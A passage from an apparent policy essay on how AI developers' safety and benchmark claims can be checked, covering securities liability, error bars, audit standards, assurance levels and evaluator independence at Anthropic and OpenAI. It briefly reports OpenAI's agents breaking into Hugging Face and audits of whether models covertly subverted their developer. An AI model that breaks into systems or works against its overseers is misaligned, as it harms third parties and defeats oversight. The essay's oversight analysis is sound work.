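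The risk is greater when a company first offers shares to the public. If its registration statement contains a material error or a misleading omission, investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving that the company intended it. A developer that copies a benchmark score from its website into the registration statement has a stricter duty to give accurate context.

A lack of statistical significance does not always excuse a company for staying silent either. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx had received reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. It argued that the reports could not matter to investors because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a general rule. A court could reject the same defense from an AI developer that had told investors its model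 was safe but kept quiet about a few serious failures.

Vague praise is hard to challenge under both advertising and securities law. Courts generally treat "the world's best model" as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on, whereas they treat "14% of tasks" as a fact they can check. This gives developers a reason to replace a weak number with vague praise.

### Should the law require error bars?

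A related weakness of the bans on misleading statements is that they may lead developers to disclose less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debate whether penalties for false statements will have this effect on what developers say about catastrophic risk. One argues that the penalty is worthwhile as long as developers must also give enough detail. This is a good argument for requiring statistics, because a developer that is allowed to report just "below our threshold" has little reason to publish a score that someone could challenge.

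A specific duty would also be easier to enforce. To punish the missing interval under SB 53, the Attorney General has to show that the sentence was materially misleading and overcome a defence of good faith and reasonableness. If the law required an interval, anyone could see that it was missing. US drug-advertising rules already list omitting the range around an average as a practice that may mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the broader complaint that SB 53 has no way to verify companies' commitments and no standards for what they must commit to.

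However, a statute can easily prescribe the wrong statistic. If it required "a 95% confidence interval", a developer whose model failed all 100 dangerous tasks could use the simple normal-approximation formula and report an interval from 0% to 0%. If it required the Wilson method, the interval would be wrong for clustered items. Legislators would have to amend the law as methods improved. A developer could also meet the requirement while testing its model with poor prompts.

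Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. For example, a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. This concern is a weaker reason to withhold information about uncertainty, since disclosing the number of tasks, the number of configurations and the width of an interval is rarely dangerous. All three state laws already let developers redact published documents to protect public safety and trade secrets.

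The number of variants is harder to regulate than the interval. A developer may test hundreds of unfinished models and thousands of prompts, most of them for reasons unrelated to the final report. A count of all of them would mean little, but developers could produce a flattering total if the law let them choose which ones to count. A workable rule might require developers to report how many configurations they scored on the same test before reaching their safety conclusion, along with the highest and lowest scores. In the invented case, the developer would report ten configurations.

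The objections apply most strongly to writing formulas into statutes, and much less to a short requirement to report uncertainty and the number of configurations tested, with a regulator setting and updating the methods. New York's new office may be able to impose such a requirement by regulation, and the Commission could revise the EU code. Publishing the statistics would be the larger change in the EU, since the AI Office can already ask for them.

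## Who can check what a report discloses?

Suppose a law did require developers to state how many configurations they had scored. The developer in the previous section's invented case scored its model in ten configurations, averaging 20%, and published only the lowest result, 14%. If it wrote "we tested one configuration", readers couldn't tell that this was false, because a developer that had tested only one would write the same thing.

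Readers also have trouble checking what a report says about discarded runs, private test items and elicitation. A developer may drop a run because the software crashed or because the score was unwelcome, and readers see only the runs it kept. It can describe a private test as 50 expert-level tasks when nobody outside the company has seen any of them. It can claim "extensive elicitation" after a few hours of work on prompts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

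An outsider with access to the model can retest it, which tends to correct a score that someone picked for being low. If the model's true success rate is 20%, its score on 100 new tasks of the same kind will be above 14% about 92% of the time. But retesting doesn't show that anyone picked the lower score. A new score of 20% is only 1.1 standard errors above 14%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The outsider needs the developer's records to find the other nine scores.

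### What auditors disclose about themselves

When an outside evaluator writes the report, readers also need to know about the evaluator. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every audit report cover six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The report should also state when its findings expire, for example after substantial further training of the model. Access is on the list because a short test, or a test of a heavily safeguarded version, can make a model look safer than it is.

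Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports written by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. They rated each feature from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen reports, including all those by outside evaluators, gave no information about selection and payment, and the other three, from developers, gave a little. Some of the missing information may be available elsewhere. For example, METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free usage.

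The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers much of the same ground. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests versions without safety filters, lists the versions it received and states publicly if its access was too limited |
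| Conflicts of interest | Discloses whether it received funding, and refuses any that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the text of its public reports |
| Transparent methods | Names the tests, tools and settings it used |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers identify confidential business information but not remove unfavourable findings |

SecureBio also says whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. This helps readers because a redacted passage could contain a dangerous laboratory detail or a result that undermines those conclusions.

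Both Audit Cards and AEF-1 depend on the auditor to describe its own work honestly. An auditor that follows both fully may still have to rely on the developer for facts such as the number of runs.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor must take on trust. They describe AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

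The last column of this table applies the levels to the developer that published 14%, and is not part of the proposal:

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could probably confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer | Whether the model scores about 14% in a new test, but not how many configurations the developer tried |
| AAL-2 | Relies less on the developer's statements | That the developer's records contain ten scores, unless someone deleted some |
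| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | That the records are probably complete, because they agree with other logs |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | That no hidden run would change the conclusion |

Auditors could find hidden tests harder to rule out than hidden training, because running a model on 100 tasks uses far less computing power than training it. Even an AAL-4 audit would not make the result more precise. If the auditor established that 14% was the only score, the 95% interval would still run from 9% to 22%.

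The records that outside investigators receive may be incomplete. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data that less experienced investigators might have missed.

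### Who approves the evaluator's report?

An auditor who finds scores missing from a report can't help the public without permission to publish them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Another treats the testers' own work and the terms of the contract as confidential. But one of the excerpts exempts results from a version that OpenAI has released to the public, so some testers could at least repeat their work after a launch.

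OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gave METR's report on GPT-5 as an example. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR included the same notice in its GPT-5.6 Sol report in June 2026.

A developer can influence a report without vetoing anything. METR and Redwood told readers that they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

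In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published that month, asks for evaluators to have full editorial control and for each company to have several evaluators, who may tell the public where they disagree. It also rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or that do other significant business with it.

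The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without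 revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, even though under its own principles it controls its public reports. A developer doesn't have to accept AEF-1's rules just because an evaluator has adopted them. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

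On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team tried ten prompts, for example, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the number. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

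Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that during internal use OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion, meaning covertly working against their developer's intentions. If Apollo examined 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. This limit assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt in the sessions it examined.

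Both companies still choose their evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't replace them with friendlier ones.

### What should stay secret?

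Developers could reduce the need for auditors by publishing everything, but some test questions, such as one about repairing a failed virus preparation, might help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out a compromise for tests of biological risk. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect the early thinking of its member companies:

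| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Main findings, the kind of participants, method of analysis, and limitations such as low statistical power |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation techniques |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, others such as government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

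Statistical power is in the public tier, so a developer that follows this scheme can't cite security to justify hiding that a study was small. Elicitation techniques are in the second tier, but the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation. If that figure is accurate, readers could tell an afternoon of work from two months of it.

The scheme has two weaknesses for anyone judging a safety claim. Detailed interpretation belongs in the second tier, so a developer could publish a verdict and withhold the reasoning that connects it to the scores. The tier in which a test's details belong can also depend on the result. If developers publish the details of tests that models fail and withhold the details of tests that models pass, the detailed public evidence will look more reassuring than the full set of results. The Forum notes that some experts want more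 openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill. This seems right, since a weak test is most likely to mislead in such cases, and publishing its details helps attackers less if the claim is true.

Under the Forum's precautionary scheme, information should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. ISED instead holds that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default.

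When facts must stay secret, an outside body that has seen the withheld material can provide an *attestation*, a written confirmation that the public description of it is accurate. For example, the body could confirm that a private test has 50 tasks and that the report includes every run. STREAM allows something similar for pre-registration, which a developer may file with a credible third party instead of publishing. How far readers can rely on an attestation depends on the outside body's access and independence.

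Developers can also attest to facts themselves. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to complete. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR still had to trust OpenAI, but a developer is less likely to mislead by accident when it answers a specific question in writing than when it never mentions the subject. Others can also check the written answers against the facts later.

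### Tests that developers never see

Evaluators can also prevent memorisation by keeping the test items away from developers altogether. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It also puts a *canary string*, a distinctive sequence of characters, in its test files. If the string turns up on a public website, the test has probably leaked.

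Chance affects the comparison between scores on shared and held-back tasks. If a model solves 160 of 200 shared tasks (80%) and 70 of 100 held-back ones (70%), z is about 1.9, just below the threshold for significance. So a small set of held-back tasks may fail to reveal even a substantial leak.

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on *sequestered* data, which developers can't see (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply datasets and tasks, developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST runs and scores the tests. It will publish each eligible model's scores with measures of their uncertainty. This takes several choices away from developers, including which items to use, how to score them and whether to give an error bar.

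AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, so they don't address most of the safety claims in model reports. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

Keeping test items secret doesn't stop developers from choosing which scores to report. NIST's road map sets no limit on how many versions of a model a developer may submit, so a company could enter ten and advertise the best score, although readers could spot this if NIST's leaderboard listed all ten. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items for wrong answers. Even with its own reviewers, Epoch AI took more than a year to discover how many FrontierMath problems were faulty.

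### Cost, scarce auditors and trade secrets

Independent testing is expensive, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticise it. An article in Tech Policy Press describes charitable funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one company. But the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, so the industry as a whole might still influence who gets the money. Some checks cost little, such as counting the scores in a developer's log, which is much cheaper than repeating the tests.

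There may be too few qualified auditors, especially once Illinois requires annual audits in 2028. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. To protect their secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one from working at another at the same time, which would worsen any shortage. METR's arrangement with Anthropic instead prevents other METR staff from seeing the embedded team's work. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting new auditors and letting organisations with different expertise work together. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would matter to a decision. For a safety claim, that might mean auditing only the two or three tests that the verdict depends on.

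Developers also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for fear of leaks, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. An auditor would need only a complete log of the test runs, not the architecture, to check the invented 14%.
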